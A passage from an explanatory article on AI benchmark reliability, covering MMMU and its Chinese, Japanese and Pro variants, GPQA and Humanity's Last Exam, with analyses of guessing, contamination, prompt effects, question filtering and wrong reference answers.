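| Faulty reasoning | 26 |
| Misunderstanding the text | 6 |
| Refusing to answer | 3 |
| Wrong reference answer or other annotation error | 2 |
| Failure to extract the answer | 1 |

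The line between failing to see something and not knowing what it means depends on the researchers' judgment. In one computer science question, GPT-4V noticed the double circles in a diagram of a simple abstract machine but didn't know that a double circle marks an "accept state", in which the machine accepts its input. The researchers classified this as lack of knowledge, but under a stricter definition of "understanding diagrams" it would be a failure to read the diagram. They also labelled some of the published examples with two causes.

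Because the analysis covers only 150 errors, the percentages for the three main causes have a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so their order could easily differ in another sample. The analysis also leaves out correct answers, some of which GPT-4V may have reached by luck or bad reasoning.

One GPT-4V error shows how answer options can influence a model's answer. A boy throws a rock horizontally from a height of 26 metres, and it must clear an obstruction 16 metres high and 40 metres away. The rock takes 1.43 seconds to fall 10 metres, so it needs a speed of 40/1.43, or about 28 m/s. GPT-4V calculated 15.8 m/s, which was not among the three options. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and changed its answer to 24.014 m/s, which matched one of the wrong options. If it had changed its answer to the correct option instead, the item would have been scored as a success.

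### Validation set and hidden test set

Yue and colleagues split MMMU into 150 development items to use as worked examples in prompts, 900 validation items with public answers, and 10,500 test items with hidden answers. According to the project page, Yue, Ni and colleagues' *A Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark for Expert AGI*, developers could submit test answers to a server for scoring from December 2023.

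Many developers report only the validation score. The results Yue and colleagues later added for Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o include no test scores, and EvalScope runs the validation set by default. Sampling error is about 3 points either way on the 900 validation questions, compared with 1 point on the full test set.

Scores also tend to be higher on the validation set. The open model LLaVA-1.6 34B scored 51.1% on validation and 44.7% on the test set. The mix of subjects accounts for about half of that gap. The validation set has exactly 30 items per subject, so literature counts as much as chemistry. Giving the 30 subjects equal weight raises the model's test score to 47.9%. The remaining 3 points could come from chance, developers tuning on the validation items, or contamination. With equal weights, GPT-4V would score 58.1% on the test set, slightly above its 56.8% on validation.

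According to *MMMU Benchmark*, a wiki page on systems-analysis.ru, the official test set answers came out in February 2026. If so, anyone can now score the larger test set without the server, which makes it easier to use and more exposed to contamination.

### Wrong reference answers

Faulty annotation accounted for three of the 150 GPT-4V errors sampled, or 2%. Since GPT-4V missed 44.3% of the test, this implies that about 0.9% of all items are faulty, though with so small a sample the figure could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.5%. The true rate may be higher, because the annotators could see the reference answers and may have accepted some that were wrong.

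Later checks have found faults in individual items. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design item carried over from MMMU into its filtered version, MMMU-Pro. A test-taker who correctly recognises the well-known work would answer "religious institution" and lose the mark, because the scoring program accepts only one letter. *JMMMU-Pro* corrected a mistake in an agriculture item translated from the MMMU validation set, though the mistake may have been introduced in translation.

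Faulty questions matter more as scores rise, even if they are only 1 or 2% of the benchmark. They account for a small share of the errors made by a model that scores 56%, but could account for a tenth or more of those made by a model that scores 90%.

### Current scores

GPT-4V's 56.8% on the validation set was among the best results of 2023, and GPT-4o reached 69.1% in 2024. In spring 2026, Codesota's *MMMU*, a leaderboard of published results, ranked Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, first with 85% and listed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 82%. LLM Stats' *MMMU (validation)* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.7%. Differences of a few points between these models mean little because the prompts and even the question sets may differ. All three scores are close to the middle student's 82.6%.

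The newest models are now mostly tested on MMMU-Pro. Vals AI, a testing company, ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first on its *MMMU Pro* leaderboard (2026) with 90.64%, and has stopped testing new models on it because scores are saturated. Vals AI notes that the best models have slightly passed the upper bound of human expert performance, but the 88.6% it refers to comes from students who took MMMU. Because MMMU-Pro is harder for models, this comparison probably understates how well they would do against those students on the same questions. By Yue and colleagues' reasoning, such models have met a necessary condition for Expert AGI, and MMMU can't show how far they still are from it.

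### Chinese and Japanese versions

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) modeled *CMMMU*, a Chinese benchmark of 12,012 new questions, on MMMU and covered the same six disciplines. They told annotators to discard questions that could be answered without the image, an instruction MMMU's annotators did not receive. They also removed every question that four language models all answered correctly from the text alone.

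GPT-4V scored 43.7% on CMMMU's test set, 12 points below its MMMU score. The drop doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the questions and formats are different too. Only 64% of CMMMU's items are multiple choice, and a quarter are fill-in-the-blank. The chance rate in business is 9.1%, compared with 24.9% in MMMU, and GPT-4V's business score fell from 64.3% to 36.3%. The difficulty tiers also have a different meaning. Zhang and colleagues assigned CMMMU's tiers by "logical difficulty rather than intellectual difficulty" and put only 12% of items in the hard tier.

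JMMMU, the Japanese version of MMMU, gives a cleaner comparison. Onohara and colleagues translated 720 MMMU validation questions from 24 subjects, including the words inside the images. They left out art, art theory, geography, history, literature and sociology, a fifth of MMMU's subjects, because much of that material is unfamiliar to Japanese people. Those six subjects therefore test knowledge that depends heavily on where someone studied. To replace them, the team wrote 600 new questions on Japanese art, heritage and history and on world history as Japanese textbooks teach it.

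The 19 models scored 4.3 points lower on average in Japanese than on the same questions in English. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 52.1% in English, and they scored 51.8% and 50.6% in Japanese. But on the new cultural questions, GPT-4o scored 66.7% and Claude 51.0%. A developer who tested only on the translated questions would have thought the two models about equally good for Japanese users.

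GPT-4o's 52.1% in English is also far below the 69.1% that OpenAI reported for the full validation set. Onohara and colleagues point out that the 24 translated subjects are harder than average, but that can't explain the whole gap. Even if GPT-4o had answered all 180 omitted questions correctly, its overall score would have been 61.7%. Test conditions must account for at least the remaining 7 points. The most likely cause is the prompt, which told models to give the option's letter without reasoning first.

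The new cultural questions also depend much more on their images. Without images, GPT-4o's score fell by only 7 points, to 44.9%, on the 720 items in English, but from 66.7% to 35.5% on the cultural questions. Onohara and colleagues kept the wording of the cultural questions short and made sure that no option stood out.

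## MMMU-Pro: MMMU rebuilt to make guessing harder

MMMU-Pro is a 2024 revision of MMMU by several of the same researchers. They removed questions that language models could answer without the images and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. They also made a second version of every question, with the text placed inside the image. Models scored 17 to 27 points lower than on MMMU. The published results allow a rough estimate of how much of that drop came from fewer lucky guesses.

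### Two questions solved without the picture

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) begins with two MMMU questions that Llama-3-70B, a language model that cannot accept images, answered correctly. One shows a political cartoon and asks which group gave the strongest support to the Grange, "represented by the standing figure in the cartoon". The options are western farmers, urban immigrants, wealthy industrialists and middle-class managers. The question names the Grange, which was a nineteenth-century farmers' organization, so Llama could choose the right answer without seeing the cartoon.

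The other question asks which stage of a bacteriophage infection (a virus attacking a bacterium) each of the letters A to E marks in a figure. Llama replied that it could not see the image, then chose the option that lists the stages in the order they happen: attachment, penetration, biosynthesis, maturation, lysis. The other three options scramble that order. The figure's letters follow the order of the stages, so a model could answer correctly without the image by knowing the biology and guessing that the stages were lettered in sequence.

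Anyone who reads the Grange question can see that the cartoon is unnecessary, but the bacteriophage question is harder to catch because it seems to need its figure.

### Filtering, adding options and taking photographs

The researchers looked for such questions with four text-only models: Llama-3-70B, Qwen2-72B, Yi-1.5-34B and Mixtral-8×22B. Each model answered every question ten times without the image, and had to choose an option even if it responded that it needed the image. A question counted as answerable by a model if the model got it right more than five times. The researchers dropped any question that was answerable by at least three of the four models.

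A model that picked at random among four options would meet that threshold on only 2% of questions. But Althoubi found that models tend to repeat the same guess, and a model that always did so would meet it on about a quarter of the questions it could only guess at. The filter therefore probably removed some questions because three models happened to guess the right answer, which leaves a larger share of questions on which such guesses are wrong. The filter was also lenient in keeping questions that two of the four models could usually solve.

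The researchers drew 1,800 questions from the remaining pool, 60 for each of the 30 subjects. They describe the draw as random, but 577 of the final questions, a third of MMMU-Pro, come from MMMU's validation set, which makes up only 8% of MMMU. The answers to that set were already public, so contamination was a risk from the start.

GPT-4o wrote additional distractors, and Claude 3.5 screened out irrelevant or illogical ones. A reviewer then checked each question and corrected or replaced bad options, and two more experts checked the result. Reviewers also removed 70 questions that had no clear connection to their image, which left 1,730. Not all of these have ten options. For example, one has only four, all photographs of large flightless birds. The published chance rate is 12.8%, which would fit if about a fifth of the questions had kept four options and the rest had ten.

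For the vision-only version, annotators displayed each question on a simulated screen and captured it as a screenshot or photograph, varying the background, font and text size. The model receives only that image. The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the vision-only score and the score on the ten-option questions with typed text. GPT-4o scores 51.9%.

### Where GPT-4o's points went

GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU's validation set and 64.7% on the MMMU-Pro questions with their original options. Its score fell to 54.0% with up to ten options and to 49.7% with vision-only input. The initial 4.4-point drop may overstate the filter's effect, because most MMMU-Pro questions come from MMMU's test set, where models tend to score lower than on the validation set.

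The 10.7-point fall from 64.7% to 54.0% is cleaner, because the questions are the same and only the options differ. Part of it is automatic, since a guess among ten options succeeds less often than a guess among four. The know-or-guess formula gives an estimate of that part. With the original options, random guessing earns 24.9%, so the share of questions that GPT-4o could answer without guessing is

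$$k = \frac{0.647 - 0.249}{1 - 0.249} = 0.530.$$

If nothing changed except the luck on the remaining 47%, its score with more options would be

$$p = 0.530 + 0.470 \times 0.128 = 0.590.$$

The drop in lucky guesses therefore accounts for 5.7 of the 10.7 points, or about half. The same calculation for other models always leaves some points unexplained.

| Model | Original options (%) | Predicted with ten options (%) | Measured with ten options (%) | Unexplained (points) |
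|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7 | 59.0 | 54.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7 | 57.9 | 55.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (August 2024) | 60.6 | 54.3 | 49.4 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 59.3 | 52.7 | 49.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.3 | 48.1 | 39.9 | 8.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 52.3 | 44.6 | 38.0 | 6.6 |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 46.8 | 38.2 | 35.9 | 2.3 |

The standard error of each score is about 1.2 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why all seven models fall short. Partial knowledge is a more likely reason. For example, a model that can rule out two of the four original options and guesses between the other two is right half the time. If two of the six new options are just as tempting, it is right a quarter of the time. Its accuracy on such questions falls by 25 points, while the formula predicts a drop of about 10. Some new options may also be correct or nearly correct, so a model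 could lose a mark for a good answer.

The extra options would lower a model's score even if it used the images exactly as before, because it would guess correctly less often and the new distractors would mislead it on some questions. The lower scores are therefore not evidence for the claim by Yue, Zheng and colleagues that the extra options force models "to engage more deeply with the multimodal content".

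One of their examples is also weaker evidence than it looks. An engineering question asks for the minimum diameter of a copper bar and originally offered 35.7, 45.7 and 55.7 mm. GPT-4o chose the correct 35.7 mm, though its working was wrong, and the researchers attribute the correct choice to luck among three options. With six more diameters to choose from, it calculated 55.68 mm and chose 55.7 mm. But 55.7 mm was also one of the original options, so the second calculation would have led to the same wrong answer with only three. The two responses differ because GPT-4o worked the problem differently, and the added options may have played no part.

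### Weak and ambiguous options

Several example questions in the MMMU-Pro paper have wrong options that are easy to rule out. One asks in which month the gap between two lines on an unemployment graph was smallest, but five of the ten options are months outside the graph's June to October range. In another, about a planet's "elliptical orbit", five options describe a circle or give an eccentricity (a measure of how stretched an orbit is) that no ellipse can have. A test-taker who knows the definition needs the diagram only to choose among the other five. In a music question, the options run from "circle the first option" to "circle the tenth option", although GPT-4o's reading of the sheet includes only four keys.

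Other options are too close to the truth. An architecture question lists both "post and lintel system" and "trabeated system", two names for the same thing. Since only one answer can be right, anyone who notices can discard both. A design question shows circles that shrink along a diagonal. The reference answer is "a rhythm with a more rare form of repetition", and GPT-4o was marked wrong for choosing "a rhythm created by using different sizes of elements", which also describes the picture.

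Silly distractors raise scores by making the chance of a lucky guess higher than 12.8%, so guessing would explain even less of GPT-4o's fall than the calculation suggests. Distractors that are arguably correct lower scores, because test-takers who understand the question can lose marks for choosing them.

The best available evidence on how common such faults are comes from a related text-only benchmark. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) expanded a collection of exam questions to as many as ten options each, also using distractors written by language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged added options that might be correct, and experts removed more than 2,200 of them. Even after that clean-up, *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of questions with implausible distractors had risen from 7% in the original to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer from 10% to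 22%. These faults were detected by a language model that agreed only moderately with human annotators on writing flaws (a kappa of about 0.5), so the increases are more informative than the exact rates. MMMU-Pro's added options went through two rounds of human review and may have fewer faults, but *MMMU-Pro* does not report how many options the reviewers rejected.

### Stable rankings, different levels

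None of the 22 models tested moved more than two places in the ranking between MMMU's validation set and the ten-option version, and the rank correlation is 0.99 (1 would mean an identical order). GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped the top two positions, a point apart.

Vision-only input changed the ranking more, though not among the top five models. VILA-1.5-40B fell from twelfth to twenty-first, scoring 14.1%, barely above chance, and LLaVA-OneVision-72B fell from eighth to thirteenth. The rank correlation with MMMU was still 0.91.

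For choosing between models in 2024, then, the old benchmark was nearly as good as the new one, because shortcuts and lucky guesses had raised all the scores without favouring particular models much. The stable order is less impressive than 0.99 suggests, because the models ranged from very weak to very strong, and the ranking of such a mixed group is hard to change.

The choice of version matters much more when a score is used to state a model's level. GPT-4o scores 69%, 65%, 54% or 50% on largely similar college questions, depending on the version, and none of these is simply the share of college questions it can answer. But MMMU-Pro left more room for higher scores, which made it useful for comparing the stronger models that followed.

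### The prompt effect

The prompt can affect scores as much as the extra options do. On ten-option questions with typed text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.7% when told to answer directly with a letter and 55.0% with a chain-of-thought prompt. That 12.3-point gain is larger than the 8.7 points it lost when the number of options increased.

The gain depends on the subject and the model. In the vision-only setting, a chain-of-thought prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 42.8% to 57.5% in business and from 23.2% to 37.7% in technology and engineering, where many questions call for calculation. In art and design, the gain was only 1.6 points. LLaVA-OneVision-72B's score in art and design fell from 37.5% to 20.4% when it reasoned first. The researchers suspect that models that follow instructions poorly lose track of the required answer format.

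Yue, Zheng and colleagues tested each model with both prompts and put the higher score in their main results. This is a reasonable way to estimate what each model can do, and picking the better of two scores adds less than a point through luck alone. But the models in the ranking did not all answer under the same instructions. Comparing a new model's direct-prompt score with the published 55.0% for Claude would make the new model look much worse than it is.

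### Human scores that nobody measured

MMMU-Pro reports "human expert" scores of 73.0%, 80.8% and 85.4% (low, medium and high), but no one took the ten-option test. The researchers estimated these scores from the answers that 90 students had given to the 577 questions MMMU-Pro shares with MMMU's validation set.

They assumed that students who had written out a solution would choose the same answer from ten options as they had from four. Where a student had given an answer without a solution, they treated it as a guess. For the medium students, 532 of the 577 answers came with solutions and 462 of those were right. Adding four lucky guesses from the other 45 gives 466, or 80.8%. (The formula uses the share of answers without a solution as the chance of a lucky guess, when it should use the chance rate. With these numbers it makes almost no difference.)

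By this estimate, the medium students lose 1.3 points when options are added, compared with GPT-4o's 10.7. The comparison is circular because the method assumes that students who had written a solution would never fall for a tempting new distractor or pick one that is arguably correct, though they could do either. The published vision-only scores for people are the same as the ten-option scores. When students did take a test in this form, in MathVerse, their accuracy was 4.5 points lower with everything in the image than with the full text.

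### Does vision-only input test reading or reasoning?

A model that misreads the words in a screenshot will get the question wrong however well it reasons. To check for this, Yue, Zheng and colleagues had models copy out the text of each question and its options, and compared the copy with the original. They counted the edits $d$, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, and calculated

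$$1 - \frac{d}{\text{length of the longer text}}.$$

A 500-character question with 40 wrong characters gets 92%.

| Model | Text recognition (%) | Ten options, typed text (%) | Vision-only input (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.3 | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 39.9 | 35.2 |
| InternVL2-Llama3-76B | 88.1 | 41.9 | 38.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 87.8 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 67.0 | 30.2 | 24.2 |
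| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 36.6 | 19.4 | 14.6 |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B could hardly read the questions, so its vision-only score reflects little else. LLaVA-OneVision-72B read about as accurately as InternVL2-Llama3-76B but lost 14 points when the text moved into the image, while InternVL2 lost 4. Telling models to write out the question before solving it hardly helped. GPT-4o scored 49.7% with that instruction and 49.4% without it.

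High average recognition doesn't rule out reading errors, because one misread minus sign can spoil a calculation. But other evidence suggests that reading isn't the main problem. GPT-4o's responses to vision-only questions were shorter, and more of each one described the question than analysed it.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, found a more extreme form of this when they turned text-only questions into images. Most of the seven models they tested skipped the step-by-step working and wrote answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter than for text. On the GSM8K word problems, InternVL3-8B scored 78.0% from text and 42.5% from images. When it first transcribed each image and then solved its own transcription, it scored 87.9%, so it could read the problems well enough. The gap closed after further training that paired images of questions with reasoning a model had written for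 the text versions. Font choice also moved accuracy by up to 38 points, so the backgrounds and fonts MMMU-Pro's annotators happened to use probably influence its scores too.

For models that read well, then, vision-only input seems largely to test whether they reason as carefully about a photographed question as about a typed one. This is useful to measure because people often send screenshots to AI models, but it is a different ability from understanding the diagrams, which are the same in both versions.

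Some of the loss may still come from the diagrams. One question shows a chart of poll respondents by age and asks what share are over 44. With typed text, GPT-4o correctly added 226, 268 and 331, and got 825 of 1,045, or 79%. From the screenshot, it read the bars one place off and got 103%. Its response stated that this was impossible but gave no valid answer. The chart may have been too small, because a screenshot has to fit the question, the options and the chart into one frame.

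Yue, Zheng and colleagues also sorted 60 of GPT-4o's vision-only errors by cause and attributed 46% to reasoning, up from 26% in the MMMU study. With 60 errors, the margin of error on the 46% is about 13 points either way. The earlier study examined a different model, GPT-4V, on questions with fewer answer options, so the increase can't be attributed to the screenshots.

The gap between text and image scores has narrowed for at least some of the strongest models. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored 95.8% on GSM8K from text and 96.5% from images, and its GPQA scores were also about a point apart. But *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that all the models it tested did worse on 500 competition mathematics problems when they were shown as images rather than text, even though the models transcribed the images well.

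### The filter and the scores in 2026

The filter removed questions that four models from 2024 could answer without images, but newer models can answer more. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave three models the MMMU-Pro questions without the images or any mention that they were missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 858 of the 1,730 right (49.6%), GPT-5.1 got 829 (47.9%) and Gemini 3 Pro got 772 (44.6%). Asadi and colleagues describe the questions as having four options, in which case the models could answer roughly 26% to 33% without guessing. If the questions had ten options, the estimate would be 36% to 42%.

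GPT-5.1's accuracy dropped in 23 of the 30 subjects when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. A blind test that announces the missing image can therefore underestimate how much a model can get from the text.

Asadi and colleagues then deleted every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without images, which left 428. On these, with images, GPT-5.1's score fell from 76.0% to 67.1%, putting it behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stayed at about 68%. The deleted questions make up three-quarters of MMMU-Pro, but they aren't necessarily all answerable without images. If three models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions.

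With the images, the best models are now close to the top of the scale, but published scores come from two versions of the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the ten-option version with one attempt per question, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In late 2026, its *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* ranked GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon first at 89%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 88%. Vals AI uses the four-option version under the same name, and its top model scores 90.64%. Its score for GPT-4o is 64.0%, close to the 64.7% that the MMMU-Pro paper reports for the original options and ten points above the ten-option figure.

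After correction for guessing, scores of 90.64% with four options and 89% with ten are both about 87%, so the two leaderboards agree more closely than their formats would suggest. Both top scores are above the estimated 85.4% for the best students. The top twelve models on Vals AI's leaderboard are within 2.6 points of one another, and each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so most of their order is uncertain.

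## GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam: questions written by experts to be hard

Specialists wrote new questions for GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) that were meant to be hard, whereas MMMU-Pro consists of old exam questions that researchers filtered and reworked. Neither GPQA nor HLE gives much evidence about reading diagrams, since GPQA has no images and only 14% of HLE's items have one. But developers often quote scores on both as evidence of scientific ability. GPQA counts a question as hard if people from outside the field get it wrong, and HLE counts it as hard if AI models do. Selecting questions that models fail also let many wrong reference answers into HLE.

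### Writing and checking GPQA

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), created by David Rein and colleagues, has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and two other experts in the same field answered each one. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried each question, with free use of web search, and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

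*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the experts, who held or were pursuing PhDs, answered 65% of the questions correctly, and the non-experts 34%. The experts' figure rises to 74% after discounting mistakes that became clear in hindsight.

In one physics question, two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the test-taker must choose which of four energy differences would let an observer tell them apart. By the uncertainty principle, a state that lasts for a time $\tau$ has an energy spread of about $\hbar/\tau$, which is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state. Only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger. The formula is easy to find online, but only for someone who realises the question is about the uncertainty principle.

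### The gap between experts and non-experts

If a test measures graduate-level science, people with graduate training should do better on it than equally capable people without it. AI2D, ScienceQA, MathVista and MMMU have no such comparison. On GPQA, the know-or-guess formula implies that the experts could answer 53% of the questions without guessing (65% using the adjusted score), while the non-experts could answer only 12%, even after half an hour of searching.

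The gap between expert and non-expert scores doesn't show what the experts gained from their training. One worked example that testers give to models is about a chemist who complains that her compounds are "on top of each other". The answer is that they have similar polarities, because such compounds travel about the same distance in chromatography, a method of separating mixtures. Anyone who has worked in a synthesis lab knows the expression, but an outsider may not think to search for chromatography. The item separates experts from non-experts well, but it tests knowledge of lab slang far more than reasoning.

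The gap is also weak evidence about models. "Google-proof" describes what a person can find in half an hour, but a model may have trained on much of the relevant literature. It could answer correctly by reasoning or by recalling a textbook passage with the same argument, and we can't tell which from the human results.

Even after the adjustment, the experts missed 26% of the questions. Some were presumably hard or outside an expert's specialty, but others may have had wrong reference answers.

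### GPQA Diamond

Most developers now report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if both experts answered it correctly and at most one of the three non-experts did. Requiring the experts to agree is a good defence against label errors, because two specialists working independently would rarely choose the same wrong option.

The rule also makes the human baselines for Diamond hard to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts next to the 198 questions, but those scores are for the full collection. labindex, a site that summarises benchmarks, gives the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. A strict reading of the rule would require 100%, so the selection probably also accepted some questions that an expert got wrong before conceding the mistake. Either way, 81.3% overestimates how other experts would do,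 because the questions were selected partly on the experts' success.

Later checks found only a few doubtful items. Experts working on *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of correct and flawed solutions, disagreed with the question authors on seven of the 198 questions. For several of those, one of the original validators had already expressed doubt. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) compared how strong and weak models answered each item and flagged six of 165 Diamond questions. On these, weak models answered almost at random, while strong models chose the same option, which was marked wrong. Either a very tempting distractor or a wrong reference answer would produce that pattern. According to labindex, the research group Epoch AI estimated that about 8% of the questions may be invalid.

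As on MMMU, even a few faulty items matter once scores are high. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard of September 1, 2026, the top three models were Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (95.45%), GPT-5.6 Sol (95.20%) and Grok 4.6 (94.70%). Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are saturated.

The top score is equivalent to nine wrong answers out of 198, and the seven doubtful questions could account for most of them. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, about 16 questions are invalid, and the leading model must have matched the reference answer on at least seven of those. It may have done so by luck or because the answers were in its training data, or the estimate may be too high. The first 17 models on the leaderboard are within about three points of one another, so their order means little.

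### How Humanity's Last Exam selects its questions

HLE has 2,500 public questions. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, organised it and invited specialists around the world to contribute. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a $500,000 prize pool for the best questions, with authorship of the paper as a further reward. Mathematics makes up 41% of the benchmark, biology and medicine 11%, and chemistry 7%.

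Questions submitted to Humanity's Last Exam were first tested on several leading models of late 2024, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question went to reviewers only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through.

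Specialists then reviewed the remaining questions in two rounds. In the first, they rated them and suggested improvements, and in the second, they and the organisers chose the final set. Reviewers did not have to check the full accuracy of a question's explanation if doing so would take more than five minutes. After the release, the organisers offered rewards to people who found errors.

About 24% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are multiple choice, with five or more options, and the rest require a short exact answer. OpenAI's o3-mini judges each response by finding the final answer and deciding whether it is equivalent to the reference. *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)* on systems-analysis.ru notes that scores vary slightly with the choice of judge and prompt.

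Because most questions are not multiple-choice, someone who guessed at random on those that are and left the rest blank would score at most 4.8%. GPT-4o scored lower, at 2.7%, because it was one of the models used to filter the questions, and the filter had removed nearly everything it could answer. Its score therefore doesn't show that it is worse than a random guesser at hard science.

### Calibration, and what the filter does to it

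HLE also asks models to state how confident they are in each answer, from 0% to 100%. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it says 70%. To measure this, the scoring program sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into groups of about 100. If group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, with average confidence $c_b$ and accuracy $a_b$, the calibration error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(c_b-a_b)^2}.$$

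A model that reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 10% right has a calibration error of 80 points. GPT-4o's calibration error was 89, which looks like extreme overconfidence.

But the filter would produce a large error even in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a model claims 80% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. If a benchmark keeps only the 200 questions the model got wrong, the model's accuracy on them is zero while its confidence is still 80%, so its calibration error is 80 percentage points. The published errors for the models used in the filter can't show how well those models judge their own answers in general. Later models were not used in the filter, but they may share some of the earlier models' confident mistakes.

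### Why wrong answers get through

A model that solves a question correctly still fails it if the reference answer is wrong. The filter therefore keeps almost every question with a wrong reference answer, while it discards most of the sound ones. If $e$ is the share of attempts with a wrong reference answer and $r$ is the share of all attempts that pass the filter, the share of wrong answers among the survivors is about

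$$\frac{e}{r}.$$

For HLE, $r$ is about 13,000/70,000, or 19%. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong reference answer, they would make up about 16% of the questions that reached the reviewers. The 3% is only an illustration, and review removed some of the errors. But the filter multiplies the contributors' initial error rate by about five, and the five-minute rule limited how many errors the reviewers could catch.

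GPQA's selection has the opposite effect, because experts usually disagree with a wrong reference answer, which keeps the question out of the Diamond subset.

One HLE question is about speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model proposes words and a larger "target" model accepts or rejects them. It asks for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. In theory the rate is 1, because it depends on the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which are identical here. The reference answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that hardware rounding makes the two calculations differ slightly. A model that answered correctly would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the filter.

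### The FutureHouse audit

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It had noticed problems while testing its agents on them. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) reports that 29% of the answers conflicted directly with peer-reviewed literature. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to defeat models, which it believed encouraged "gotcha" questions.

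One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which only a few atoms have ever existed. The auditors called the question trivia and objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that it may not behave like a noble gas, and that papers listing the Earth's noble gases don't include it.

Another question asks what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating. The options include nectar and several species found only in New Zealand, where there are no snakeflies, so the reference answer is nectar. The auditors found no good source for snakeflies eating nectar. A test-taker could still choose nectar by elimination, so the question tests knowledge of geography as much as of insects.

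The 29% of answers that conflict with published evidence are not necessarily wrong, since published papers also conflict with each other. The stated 95% margin of 3.7 points also looks too narrow. A random sample would need about 580 answers to achieve it, but HLE has only about 450 chemistry and biology questions, including those with images. If 3.7 points is instead one standard error, the 95% margin is about 7 points, which gives a range of 22% to 36%.

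The maintainers responded by having experts re-review a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, and estimated a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, which they said was close to FutureHouse's method. So the dispute is partly about how many experts must object before a question counts as faulty. Phan and colleagues report a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set.

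They argue that such rates are normal for questions at this level. GPQA's experts missed 26% of the full set, but they had to work out the answers themselves. A reviewer who sees the reference answer and its explanation should find it easier to agree, so a disagreement rate of 15% to 18% is more worrying than it looks next to GPQA's 26%.

### Corrected versions

FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that both human experts and its AI tools had validated. Removing doubtful answers makes the scores more trustworthy, but requiring AI tools to confirm the answers may have removed sound questions that are too hard for AI. The maintainers announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating.

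In *HLE-Verified*, the largest revision so far, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts check each question, reference answer and explanation. They also gave each question to several strong models eight times and compared the responses with the reference answer. They approved 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and classed the remaining 689 as uncertain.

These counts overstate how much HLE's errors affect scoring, because many corrections changed only the explanation, which the judge ignores. The published scores imply that about 26% of the text-only items, or roughly 560, had a corrected question or reference answer. Some of those corrections fixed only notation. In computer science, the main fault in 95% of the defective question texts was formatting that obscured the meaning.

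In the table below, the scores on unchanged items are calculated from the other columns.

| Model | All text items, original (%) | All text items, corrected version (%) | Unchanged items (%) | Corrected items, before (%) | Corrected items, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 48 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 46 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 40 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
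| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 36 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 24 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The corrections raised each model's overall score by 8 to 10 points but did not change the order of these five models. As with MMMU-Pro, the benchmark version affects models' scores more than their ranking.

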